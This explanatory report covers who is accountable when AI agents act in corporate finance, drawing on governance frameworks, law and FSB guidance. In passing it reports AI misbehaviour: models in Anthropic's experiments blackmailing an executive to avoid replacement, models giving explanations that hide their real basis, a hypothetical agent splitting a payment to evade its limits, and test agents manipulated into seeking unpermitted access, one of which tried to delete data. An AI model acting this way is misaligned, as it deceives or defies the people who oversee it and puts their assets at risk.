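# Who Is Accountable When AI Agents Act in Finance: Agents, Operators and Institutions

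## The parties, the terms and the basic division of accountability

Companies and banks use AI agents to prepare, and sometimes carry out, payments, accounting entries, trades and credit decisions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses tools to act. When an agent's action goes wrong, someone has to explain it and someone may have to pay for it. A widely stated principle divides this accountability between a person and an institution, and assigns none to the agent. Under this principle, a named person in a finance role authorizes each consequential action. An action is consequential if it is costly or impossible to reverse and it moves assets, binds the company, changes its records or affects a person's rights. The institution, the legal entity that deploys the agent, remains responsible for the policy, controls and boundaries within which the agent and the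 person work.

### The three parties and an example payment

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes an agent as a system that interprets a goal, breaks it into smaller steps, looks up relevant knowledge, calls tools or other systems, checks intermediate results, and returns or executes a result within set boundaries. Older process automation repeats fixed steps and a chatbot only answers questions, whereas an agent can read an invoice, compare it with the purchase order and queue a payment.

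In this report, the operator is the person in a finance role who runs the agent or authorizes its actions, such as a payables clerk or a treasurer. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, instead applies "operator" to the institution that deploys the system, so the "operator liability" it describes falls on the institution, not the treasurer.

Suppose a manufacturer's payables agent proposes paying a supplier EUR 480,000, two days after the supplier's bank details changed in the manufacturer's records. Under the manufacturer's policy, the agent may pay alone up to EUR 10,000 per payment and EUR 50,000 per payee per day. A treasury manager approves payments up to EUR 250,000, and the group treasurer approves anything larger. Changed bank details also require a call to a known number, meaning one the company held before it received the change request. The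 call guards against criminals who pose as the supplier to redirect payments, and it must go to a known number because any number in their request would reach them.

The agent has prepared the payment but cannot send it. The group treasurer decides whether it goes out. The manufacturer set the limits, chose the agent and built the payment system, which should hold the money until the call has been made and the payment approved.

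### Accountability, responsibility, liability and authority

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing, and much of the confusion about AI agents starts there.

"Accountability" began as a bookkeeping term. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) draws on earlier scholarship to trace the term to 1085, when William I of England made landholders report a count of their possessions. Bovens defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum may ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

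Bovens argues that that last element, the possibility of consequences, is essential because without it the actor is only supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums such as ombudsmen often lack the formal power to punish, and because forums can also approve and reward. He also distinguishes transparency from accountability, since a body can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it. He was writing about European Union officials and agencies, but he allows the actor to be an individual or an organisation, so the definition also applies fairly easily to companies. The group treasurer answers to the chief financial officer, while the manufacturer answers to its auditors and owners and, if somebody sues, to a court.

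Writing on AI systems often uses "accountability" more loosely. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses it to mean that decisions remain attributable and explainable, and its main tool is a "decision journal" of inputs, policy conditions, actions and human approvals. Bovens would count such a journal as material for an account, but a company could keep flawless journals and still have nobody who must answer questions about them. The paper also refers to assigning responsibility "across human and AI participants", which fits poorly with the three-part principle.

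Responsibility here means the duty to do a task or look after an area. A payables clerk may be responsible for phoning the supplier, while the head of payables is accountable for whether the call happened. Many companies record this distinction in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Bovens notes that French, Spanish, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability", so a multinational can lose the distinction when it translates its payment policy.

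Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss or bear a penalty. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* describes three ways to assign liability for what AI agents do. In the first, the developer is liable, as with a defective product. In the second, the deploying institution is liable, whoever built the system. In the third, developers, institutions and overseers share liability according to their roles. None of the three makes the agent itself liable, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* reports that existing US law does not allow an agent to be held liable.

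Authority is the power, granted by the institution, to make an action take effect on its behalf. It comes before the action, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. An actor can have either authority or accountability without the other. The payables agent has authority to send EUR 9,000 but is not accountable for sending it. A treasury manager with a limit of EUR 250,000 has no authority to sign off the EUR 480,000, but will have to account for the signature.

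What the institution must be able to show depends on how much authority the agent has. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority: to assist, to recommend, to act with approval and to act autonomously. A credit agent that summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the lender authorises the agent to refuse the loan, the lender must be able to explain and review that refusal later, even if the underlying model is the same. The manufacturer's agent has two of these kinds of authority because it acts autonomously on small payments and with approval on large ones.

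### Policy, mandate and the three lines

An operating policy is the institution's approved set of rules on who may do what, up to what limit and with what checks. The manufacturer's payment limits and call-back rule are part of its operating policy.

The policy depends on the broader "control environment", a term whose standard definition comes from COSO, a private body sponsored by five US-based accounting, finance and audit associations. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines it as the standards, processes and structures that form the basis for internal control across the organisation. It includes ethical values, board oversight, the assignment of authority, the recruitment of competent staff and the incentives they work under. Individual checks, such as approvals, reconciliations and the call to the supplier, are "control activities". Whether a clerk feels free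 to hold up an urgent EUR 480,000 payment because nobody is answering the phone depends on the control environment.

Agents can subtly weaken this arrangement. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) warns that when agents work through outside services, rules that were built into approval workflows and permission structures can end up as informal instructions to the agent. The company remains responsible for the resulting decisions but has lost the controls it used to govern them.

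A mandate is a recorded grant of authority with a purpose, limits, an expiry date and an owner. David Lee Kuo Chuen, a professor at Singapore University of Social Sciences, gave a fuller list to INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the professional body CPA Australia. He would require every finance agent capable of material actions to have an identity, a human sponsor, a permitted purpose, a financial limit, approved tools, an expiry date and a means of revocation.

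Segregation of duties means that whoever initiates a transaction may not also approve it. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an AI accounting system that builds this rule into its access rights, so that no single role can both record and approve a transaction. For AI systems, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) also advises companies to separate the people who configure a system from those who approve or review its output. An employee who can raise the amount an agent may pay without approval from EUR 10,000 to EUR 500,000 can in effect approve supplier payments up to the new limit. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) more broadly treats the design of an agent as an exercise of authority that needs documentation and independent audit.

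Under Uniqus' consultancy guide *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a company's financial reporting controls apply to an agent if, among other things, it initiates or records transactions or changes relevant master data (the standing records on suppliers and accounts). If one agent can both update a supplier's bank account number and propose a payment to that account, a single forged email may corrupt both steps.

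The three lines model divides the work of managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which maintains the model, replaced its earlier paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* summarises the roles in the new version: operational management owns and manages risks day to day (first line), specialist risk functions advise, monitor and challenge (second line), and internal audit gives independent assurance (third line). *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) applies the model to AI agents in finance. The first line owns the agents and the decisions about their authority, the second sets risk policy and oversees containment, and the third audits whether the controls work. The board and senior management remain accountable for approving policy and for risk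 appetite, meaning how much risk the firm will accept. The manufacturer's treasury, payables and group treasurer are all in the first line.

### Who has stated the principle

The principle has no clear single origin, and its parts predate AI agents. COSO's 2013 framework described internal control as something people carry out, and one of its seventeen principles is that organisations should hold individuals accountable for their control duties. Several 2026 publications extended this to AI, with different emphases.

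COSO released its guidance on generative AI on 23 February, according to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026). The guidance calls for each AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for outcomes, and it places that owner within the company's wider control environment. In June, Koch and Wellbrock proposed a "Human Responsibility Core", a principle under which people retain responsibility and accountability while agents do more of the work. They describe their framework as a conceptual proposal that still needs testing in case studies.

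Gong, Samawi and Medda of University College London are especially explicit in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (August 2026), writing that "Accountability does not transfer to software". In their account, the agent's identifier establishes which actor acted, while a named natural person and the governing body remain responsible for the mandate and its consequences. They propose a control system that checks each agent's proposed transaction before it can take effect, and they tested it on 48 constructed cases. They acknowledge that these cases could not show whether a named owner is competent or whether a policy is sensible. Their accountability principle is therefore a design rule that the experiment did not test.

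In their version, the named person who owns the mandate need not be the person who approves a given payment, a distinction missing from the short form of the principle. Routine, low-risk payments pass automatic checks with no human approval, while large or unusual ones go to approvers who are independent of the mandate's owner. Lee concentrates on the approver, and says a named human should approve "material, irreversible or external-facing actions", such as payment releases. At least one company reportedly does this. Payhawk, which sells spending software, reports that a treasury specialist at a global manufacturer told a panel that no material payment leaves the company without human release. A vendor's account of one remark is weak evidence of general practice. Payhawk's blog also makes the useful point that someone who signs off one payment is accountable for that payment, while someone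 who signs off the rules for thousands of payments is accountable for all the limits those rules set.

### If the money goes to a fraudster

Suppose the EUR 480,000 leaves and the new account belongs to a criminal. Who answers depends on what failed.

| What happened | Who answers | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody called the supplier, and the group treasurer approved anyway | The group treasurer, and the employee with the duty to call | Why the approval came without evidence of a call; why the call did not happen |
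| An employee called the number in the change request | That employee, and the manager who trained and supervised the team | Why they did not use the known number |
| The payment system released the money without the group treasurer's approval | The manager who owns the payment controls, and senior management | Why the system allowed a release outside policy |
| The agent sent the sum in small pieces under its solo limit | The owner of the agent's mandate | Why the limits and monitoring did not catch the pattern |
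| Everyone followed the policy and the fraud still worked | The managers and board members who approved the policy | Why they judged one call to be enough |

In the small-pieces case, the two limits on the agent slow the fraud but do not prevent it. Splitting EUR 480,000 into payments of EUR 10,000 would take 48 payments. The daily cap of EUR 50,000 per payee allows five of them a day, so the full sum would take ten days. The company therefore has nine nights in which to notice, and the mandate's owner has to explain what monitoring was in place during them.

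The table includes the agent only as part of what happened. Its logs matter as evidence if the company can tell the agent's actions from those of its staff. Many companies apparently cannot. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity.

A person can also be accountable without being at fault. If a colleague falsified the record of the call, the group treasurer still has to explain the approval to the chief financial officer, who may well accept the explanation. Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible.

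The supplier will still want its EUR 480,000, but none of this settles whether the manufacturer, its bank or somebody else bears the loss. That is a matter of liability, which depends on law and contract. Inside the company, the group treasurer's approval does not relieve the institution of its own accountability. If the approval screen showed the supplier's name and the amount but not that the bank details had changed two days earlier, the group treasurer can fairly cite the omission, and the managers who designed and accepted the screen are accountable for it.

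## Why the AI agent does not carry accountability itself

To be accountable, someone must be able to explain what they did, face consequences for it and repay any missing money. An AI agent owns nothing, has no legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name) and holds no office from which anyone could dismiss it. It should therefore be left out of the division of accountability. If a company names the agent as the accountable party, a supplier still waiting for its EUR 480,000 has no one to pursue.

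Compensating for a loss, however, is a matter of liability rather than accountability. A group treasurer can be accountable for a bad approval without personally owing the supplier money, so an agent's lack of money does not by itself show that the agent is not accountable. That conclusion depends on the other premises, some of which are weaker than they look.

### Testing the premises

The weakest argument against holding an AI agent accountable is that it cannot explain itself. A payables agent can give a fluent answer when asked why it sent a payment, possibly a more detailed one than a tired clerk would give, but it is hard to know whether that answer describes what caused the payment. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions,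 and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old now, and people also invent reasons after the fact. Still, an auditor can question a clerk's colleagues, and a clerk who lies risks losing their job.

Financial authorities treat an agent's explanations as records for people to use. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB suggested documenting an agent's reasoning at each autonomous decision point, along with the tools and data it used. It expected these records to improve staff's understanding but said they would not provide full explainability.

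Bovens's notion of consequences is broad enough to include some of the things that can happen to an agent. The manufacturer can suspend its payables agent or cut its solo limit from EUR 10,000 to zero, and a developer can retrain a model so that it repeats a mistake less often. But the loss from a suspension falls on the manufacturer, which can no longer use the tool. Kropp, a commentator quoted in Allwork.Space's *Treating AI Like a Coworker May Be Making Employees Less Accountable* (2026), makes the point in terms of employment, saying that nobody can hire or fire an AI system and that it gets no performance reviews.

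Threatening to replace an AI agent can make it behave worse. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Some of the models blackmailed the executive. The scenarios were artificial, but they give little support to the idea that the prospect of punishment would make an agent careful.

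Under current law, an AI agent cannot own assets. It may have access to a bank account, but the money belongs to the account's owner. Legislators could change this. They long ago allowed companies, which also have no minds or bodies, to own property and to sue.

Finally, naming the agent leaves nobody accountable only if the company names it instead of a person. The argument does not rule out giving the agent duties of its own while the treasurer and the manufacturer keep all of theirs. It is strongest against attempts to substitute the agent for a person, and the best-known legal example of such an attempt involves an airline.

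### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after their grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability regarding misinformation*, a chatbot on the airline's website suggested customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, to claim the difference between the fares, put at 880 Canadian dollars.

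Business Law Today reports that Air Canada admitted its chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the page on bereavement travel, and argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the website. The airline also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal took Air Canada's submission to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. It answered that the chatbot, though interactive, was still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat window (Sookman, 2024).

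Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. According to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 dollars in damages and the rest in interest and tribunal fees.

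Commentators often overstate the Air Canada case by citing it as a court's rejection of AI personhood. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody gave evidence on what kind of chatbot it was or who had programmed it. The tribunal used the phrase "separate legal entity" to interpret a vaguer argument, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts.

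Air Canada's argument would also have failed if a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same wrong advice, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. A bank therefore does not reduce its liability for a lending agent by describing it as a digital colleague.

### How the law attributes automated acts

Air Canada's chatbot gave bad information, whereas a finance agent may place an order or send money. Legal rules for such automated acts predate the current generation of AI.

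The main US text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one.

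Section 14 establishes that such a contract can exist. Section 9 links it to a particular person by attributing an electronic record to the person whose act it was. The drafters' official comments explain that an electronic agent is a tool, and that what the tool does counts as an act of the person using it. An electronic agent is therefore not an agent in the older legal sense of a person who acts for somebody else. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that acted autonomously, and they left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

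The international counterpart is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The Model Law covers systems whose output is unpredictable as well as those that follow fixed rules.

Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties to the contract have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, as well as the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The user does not have to know about the system's individual operations, and an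 unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

Suppose the manufacturer's AI agent pays a supplier EUR 9,000 overnight. The manufacturer deployed the agent, set its limits and owed the money, so the payment is the manufacturer's act. A software company does not become the agent's user just by hosting it. If a clerk started the agent, the ordinary law of agency still determines whether the clerk acted for the manufacturer, because UNCITRAL did not intend Article 7 to replace that law.

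The guide describes attribution as a step that ordinarily comes before the rules on liability apply, so it does not settle who is liable. If the agent sends EUR 480,000 to a criminal's account, Article 7 attributes the payment to the manufacturer, but other law determines whether the manufacturer still owes the supplier. An optional Article 8 lets a party disown certain unexpected actions, which matters most when two firms' systems deal with each other. Article 10 rules out a defence similar to Air Canada's. Unless the law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot avoid the consequences solely because it used an automated system.

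The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and it covers only contracts, so it does not govern a negligence claim like Moffatt's. It also leaves much for the parties to agree between themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for such agreements, but the European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved the May 2026 version.

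Financial supervisors have reached a similar position through rules written for firms in general. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and bad practice on 19 October 2026 and proposed no new rules for AI. Firms that use AI tools remain responsible for what happens to consumers, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises the FCA's message as being that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

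### The responsibility gap

Rules of attribution identify who bears the legal consequences, but they do not settle whether that person deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some machines act in ways for which nobody deserves blame.

Matthias started from the idea that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine controls its design and the operator controls its use, so if the operator follows the instructions and the machine fails, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning system keeps changing its behaviour in response to experience, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither could fairly be held morally responsible or liable. He thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines,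 which left a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

His conclusion is least convincing on liability. The law already makes people pay for harm they neither foresaw nor controlled, as when an employer pays for a driver's carelessness. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from an activity should bear its costs, and that reasoning also applies to a company that saves money by using a payables agent.

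Matthias's argument is stronger when it comes to blame. In its June draft, the FSB noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents. A treasury manager who never saw a step had no useful control over it.

Yet people can foresee a type of failure without foreseeing the specific event. The manufacturer's staff may not have predicted that its agent would split one large payment into 48 small ones, but someone there could have predicted that an agent with a limit per payment might make many payments. That person could have lowered the limit, added an alert or decided against using the agent, and it is fair to ask why they did none of these. Giving an unpredictable system access to a bank account is also a foreseeable risk that people choose to take.

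This narrows the gap in responsibility but does not always close it. A company could test its agent thoroughly, set sensible limits, watch it closely and still suffer a loss that no reasonable person would have anticipated. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, but the company must still explain what happened and may have to pay.

The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems when risks emerged. National Law Review reports that adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Those firms could have avoided the gaps by assigning responsibility for governance before deployment.

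Even where Matthias is right that people are not responsible for what a machine does, his argument gives no reason to hold the software responsible instead. Holding the agent itself accountable would require a further proposal, such as the one the European Parliament once suggested.

### Electronic personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that asked the European Commission to study ways of handling damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One longer-term option was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This option never became law.

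The law already treats companies, which have no bodies, as legal persons that can be sued, and it could treat AI agents similarly. If the law gave a payables agent legal personality and required it to hold EUR 1 million, the supplier could claim against that fund without first establishing whether the manufacturer, the software vendor or a careless employee caused the loss.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to a proposal to give robots legal personality. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and they argued that no existing model of legal personality fitted. Treating a robot like a natural person would imply human rights for it, such as a right to dignity or to pay. The company model did not fit either, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it.

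Someone also has to put money into the agent's fund. If the manufacturer puts in EUR 50,000 and the agent loses EUR 480,000, the supplier could be EUR 430,000 short while the manufacturer treats its liability as capped. Legislators could require a fund or an insurance policy large enough to cover the full loss, but then that fund or policy protects the supplier, and the agent's legal personality adds little.

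Limited liability is not objectionable in itself, since ordinary companies also leave creditors unpaid when they fail. But a failed company's directors owe duties, and a liquidator can question them. An electronic person would need human representatives to fill that role, so people would still be accountable. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The Parliament itself took the same view in a resolution of October 2020.

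### Legal duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) makes the more modest proposal that the law place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. In high-stakes settings, developers would have to design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people the agents work for tell them to. The proposal is aimed especially at government, but it carries over to finance fairly easily.

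One worry is that an obedient AI agent could make fraud easier. A finance director who wants to falsify the accounts usually needs help, and a bookkeeper may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent that simply follows instructions removes that obstacle, whereas an agent that follows the law would refuse to backdate an invoice.

Earlier scholars tended to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They also cite corporate personhood as an earlier change in who or what could have legal obligations.

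O'Keefe and colleagues reject the principle that "the agent has no accountability" if it means that the law should expect nothing of the agent's own conduct. Their proposal is still compatible with the view that the agent cannot be the one who answers afterwards. Developers can use a legal duty on the agent to decide what to build, and courts can use it to judge what the agent did, but someone else still has to pay the fine.

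If an agent misreads a sanctions rule and blocks a lawful payment, the unpaid supplier will want a person to complain to. A company might also cite its agent's legal training as proof that it took enough care, and courts would have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

### The withdrawn "synthetic employees" proposal

The FSB briefly recommended an analogy that made AI agents seem more like staff. Its draft of 10 June 2026 listed steps financial institutions could take to oversee generative AI and AI agents. The last was to adapt human resources controls to agents, as their use grows, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees".

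The FSB gave no further reason, but the surrounding items suggest that banks could build on the controls they already use for staff. These items include giving each agent an individual identifier, requiring dual authorisation above a certain value and prohibiting some actions altogether. A bank that gives a new trader an identity, a limit and a supervisor could start from the same routine when it introduces an agent.

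The FSB stated elsewhere in the same list that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the monitoring, so it was not proposing to make agents accountable. The draft was also a non-binding menu of practices.

The final guidance, published on 15 October, dropped the phrase "synthetic employees". CNA, a Singapore-based news outlet, reported that firms should instead recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest from financial institutions and the distinct risks and controls involved. None of these reasons specifically explains why it dropped the phrase.

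Human resources controls are an imperfect model for governing AI agents because they assume an employee who understands the purpose behind an instruction. A clerk told to clear all overdue invoices by Friday knows not to pay forged ones, but an agent might treat every unpaid invoice as an obstacle to its goal. The controls also depend on people caring about keeping their jobs, which does not apply to an agent.

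The label may also affect human colleagues. Kropp told Allwork.Space that employees who worked with AI tools presented as human-like felt able to shift accountability from themselves to the technology. If that happens in a payments team, staff may not call the supplier because everyone assumes the synthetic colleague has checked. Identifiers, limits and approval rules work without the label.

Agents also change faster than employees do. According to the final report quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank may reasonably review a clerk once a year, but it needs to reassess an agent the day somebody connects it to a new payment system.

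## What the institution answers for: policy, controls and boundaries

The manufacturer's payables agent can spend EUR 10,000 on its own because people at the manufacturer decided it could. The institution is accountable for that decision and for the ones behind it, including how much risk to accept, what limits to set and which systems enforce them. It stays accountable even when no employee approved the payment that went wrong, or when the problem is a missing control.

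### From the board to the agent's mandate

Authority passes from the board to an agent through several decisions, and each should leave a record. Someone has to make each decision, though in a small company one person may make several of them.

| Step | Who decides | Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The board | A statement of acceptable risk, with any banned uses of agents | Each manager works to a private idea of an acceptable loss |
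| Operating policy | A policy or risk committee | The approved policy, with its date and version | Nobody can say what counts as a breach |
| Delegation schedule | The chief financial officer, under powers from the board | A list of limits for each role and each agent | Approvers cannot show that they had authority |
| Mandate | The head of the business area, after a review by the risk function | A grant with a purpose, limits and a named owner | Nobody owns what the agent does below its limit |
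| Identity | The team that manages system access | A unique identifier in the company's list of agents | Logs cannot separate the agent's actions from a clerk's |
| Tool permissions | The owner of each connected system | An access list | The agent can do things that its mandate does not cover |
| Expiry date | The mandate's owner | A renewal or a revocation | The agent keeps its access after its purpose has gone |

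In its June draft, the FSB distinguished risk appetite from risk tolerance, which sets the boundaries for a specific risk. It suggested that boards could prohibit some uses of AI outright, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. It also expected boards to receive reports on failures, audits and high-risk uses, because otherwise they cannot tell whether anyone respects the boundaries they set.

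A board's statement has to be specific enough to turn into a limit. The person writing the delegation schedule can't derive one from "We have a low appetite for AI risk." Suppose the manufacturer's board instead decides that no more than EUR 1 million a day may leave the company without a person's approval. The agent may pay each supplier up to EUR 50,000 a day, so if the manufacturer has 200 suppliers, the agent could pay out EUR 10 million in one day without breaking either of its limits. Whoever translated the board's figure into the schedule should have added a cap on the agent's total daily payments.

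An agent's permissions can also exceed its mandate. A mandate may confine the agent to paying approved invoices, but if its login also lets it edit supplier records, the mandate alone cannot stop it from doing so. The FSB warned that an agent doing an unimportant task may still have access to sensitive data or systems, and could cause serious harm if it acts outside its parameters. Institutions therefore need to review an agent's access as carefully as its mandate.

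According to the FSB, banks that use agents have added the agents' identifiers, available tools, components and guardrails to their AI inventories, the central lists of where they use AI. Some of the more mature banks "certify" an agent, meaning they review it, approve it for use within defined boundaries and record its permitted scope. Certification is most useful where a bank reuses one agent in several processes. An agent that is safe when it matches invoices may be unsafe where it can also release money, so the bank needs to know about both the agent and each use.

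Singapore's central bank has taken a similar approach. According to Hopper's *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, the bank's SAFR framework sorts agent activity into payments and treasury, wealth advice, and client engagement. Each category has its own mandate, real-time validation and audit log.

Expiry dates are easy to neglect because missing one causes no immediate problem. A company might set up an agent to clear a year-end backlog of invoices and still have it holding payment rights in June, after its owner has moved to another job. With an expiry date, somebody has to check whether the company still needs the agent and who owns it now.

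Staff can also bypass the chain by using an AI tool that nobody authorised, known as "shadow AI". The institution cannot produce a mandate for such a tool, but it is usually still accountable for the result, because it decided which systems employees could connect to outside software and could have looked for unauthorised connections.

### How the three lines divide the work

Payables and treasury, the manufacturer's first line, decide what the agent is for, propose its limits, watch its payments and stop it if something looks wrong. The mandate's owner belongs to the first line because the people who benefit from the agent should also manage its risks.

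The second line, the risk and compliance functions, challenges those proposals. It also sees across the whole company, as no single department does. Payables, travel and payroll might each run an agent with a sensible limit while the three agents together exceed what the board accepted. A risk officer with a complete inventory of agents could notice that, but the head of payables probably could not.

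Internal audit, the third line, tests whether the arrangement works. An auditor might submit a payment of EUR 10,001 in a test environment to see whether the system blocks it, or pick ten renewed mandates and ask for evidence that someone reviewed them. The FSB considered it essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from development teams, and that the people doing this work have enough skill and standing to challenge others. A small audit department may have nobody who can test an agent, which leaves the institution largely without a third line for its agents.

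Responsibility is harder to divide when an agent helps to write the controls. One large bank described by the FSB runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. The case study does not separate the agent's effect from that of the bank's other measures.

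The fraud team keeps formal authority over the rules, but someone outside the team should check how often it rejects the agent's proposals. If the team approves nearly all of them, the proposals may be very good, or the reviewers may no longer be reading them.

Another bank in the FSB's draft found that leaving AI development to separate business units had limits, and created a central group that reports to the chief executive. That group decides which uses to prioritise, coordinates their deployment and applies risk, security and compliance standards consistently. Central control makes a complete inventory easier, but it gives one group the task of both speeding up adoption and applying the rules, so the second line needs to remain outside that group.

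### The Financial Stability Board's final practices

The FSB's final guidance of 15 October 2026 sets out 12 practices that cover much of this chain. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), four of them concern the whole organisation. Under these, the board and senior management align AI use with the firm's strategy and risk appetite (practice 1). The firm assigns clear responsibilities (2), brings AI into its existing risk management and records where it uses AI (3), and updates its governance as the technology changes (4).

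The other eight cover an AI system from selection to daily use. The firm assesses the importance and risk of each use before and after deployment (5), and chooses technology that suits the purpose and the risk (6). It keeps its data accurate and secure (7), and adds controls where it cannot explain a system's output well (8). It tests and monitors performance (9), maintains human oversight in proportion to the risk (10), guards against cyber threats (11) and manages its dependence on outside providers (12).

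Practice 5 relies on a distinction between materiality and risk, which the FSB explained in its June draft. Materiality is how much a use matters to the institution's viability, critical operations and legal duties, and risk is the harm the use could do. A firm should assess the risk before and after it applies its controls, since the difference shows how heavily it depends on them working. It should also repeat the assessment after an incident, or when it extends a use to something critical.

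A case study in the final report shows why the testing matters. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found during tests that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer learned this before the agents could do damage in live systems, and earlier than it would have by relying on the wording of its policy.

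The FSB kept the same 12 headings between its June draft and its final version in October, but tightened the advice on agents. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the draft already called for limits on what agents could do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain value. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version also treats more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

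InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final guidance, also notes that the intensity of oversight should depend on a use's importance and risk and on the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The June draft contained almost the same list. The instruction to define triggers is more demanding, because a supervisor can ask to see them. According to DIGIT, the FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and outside providers.

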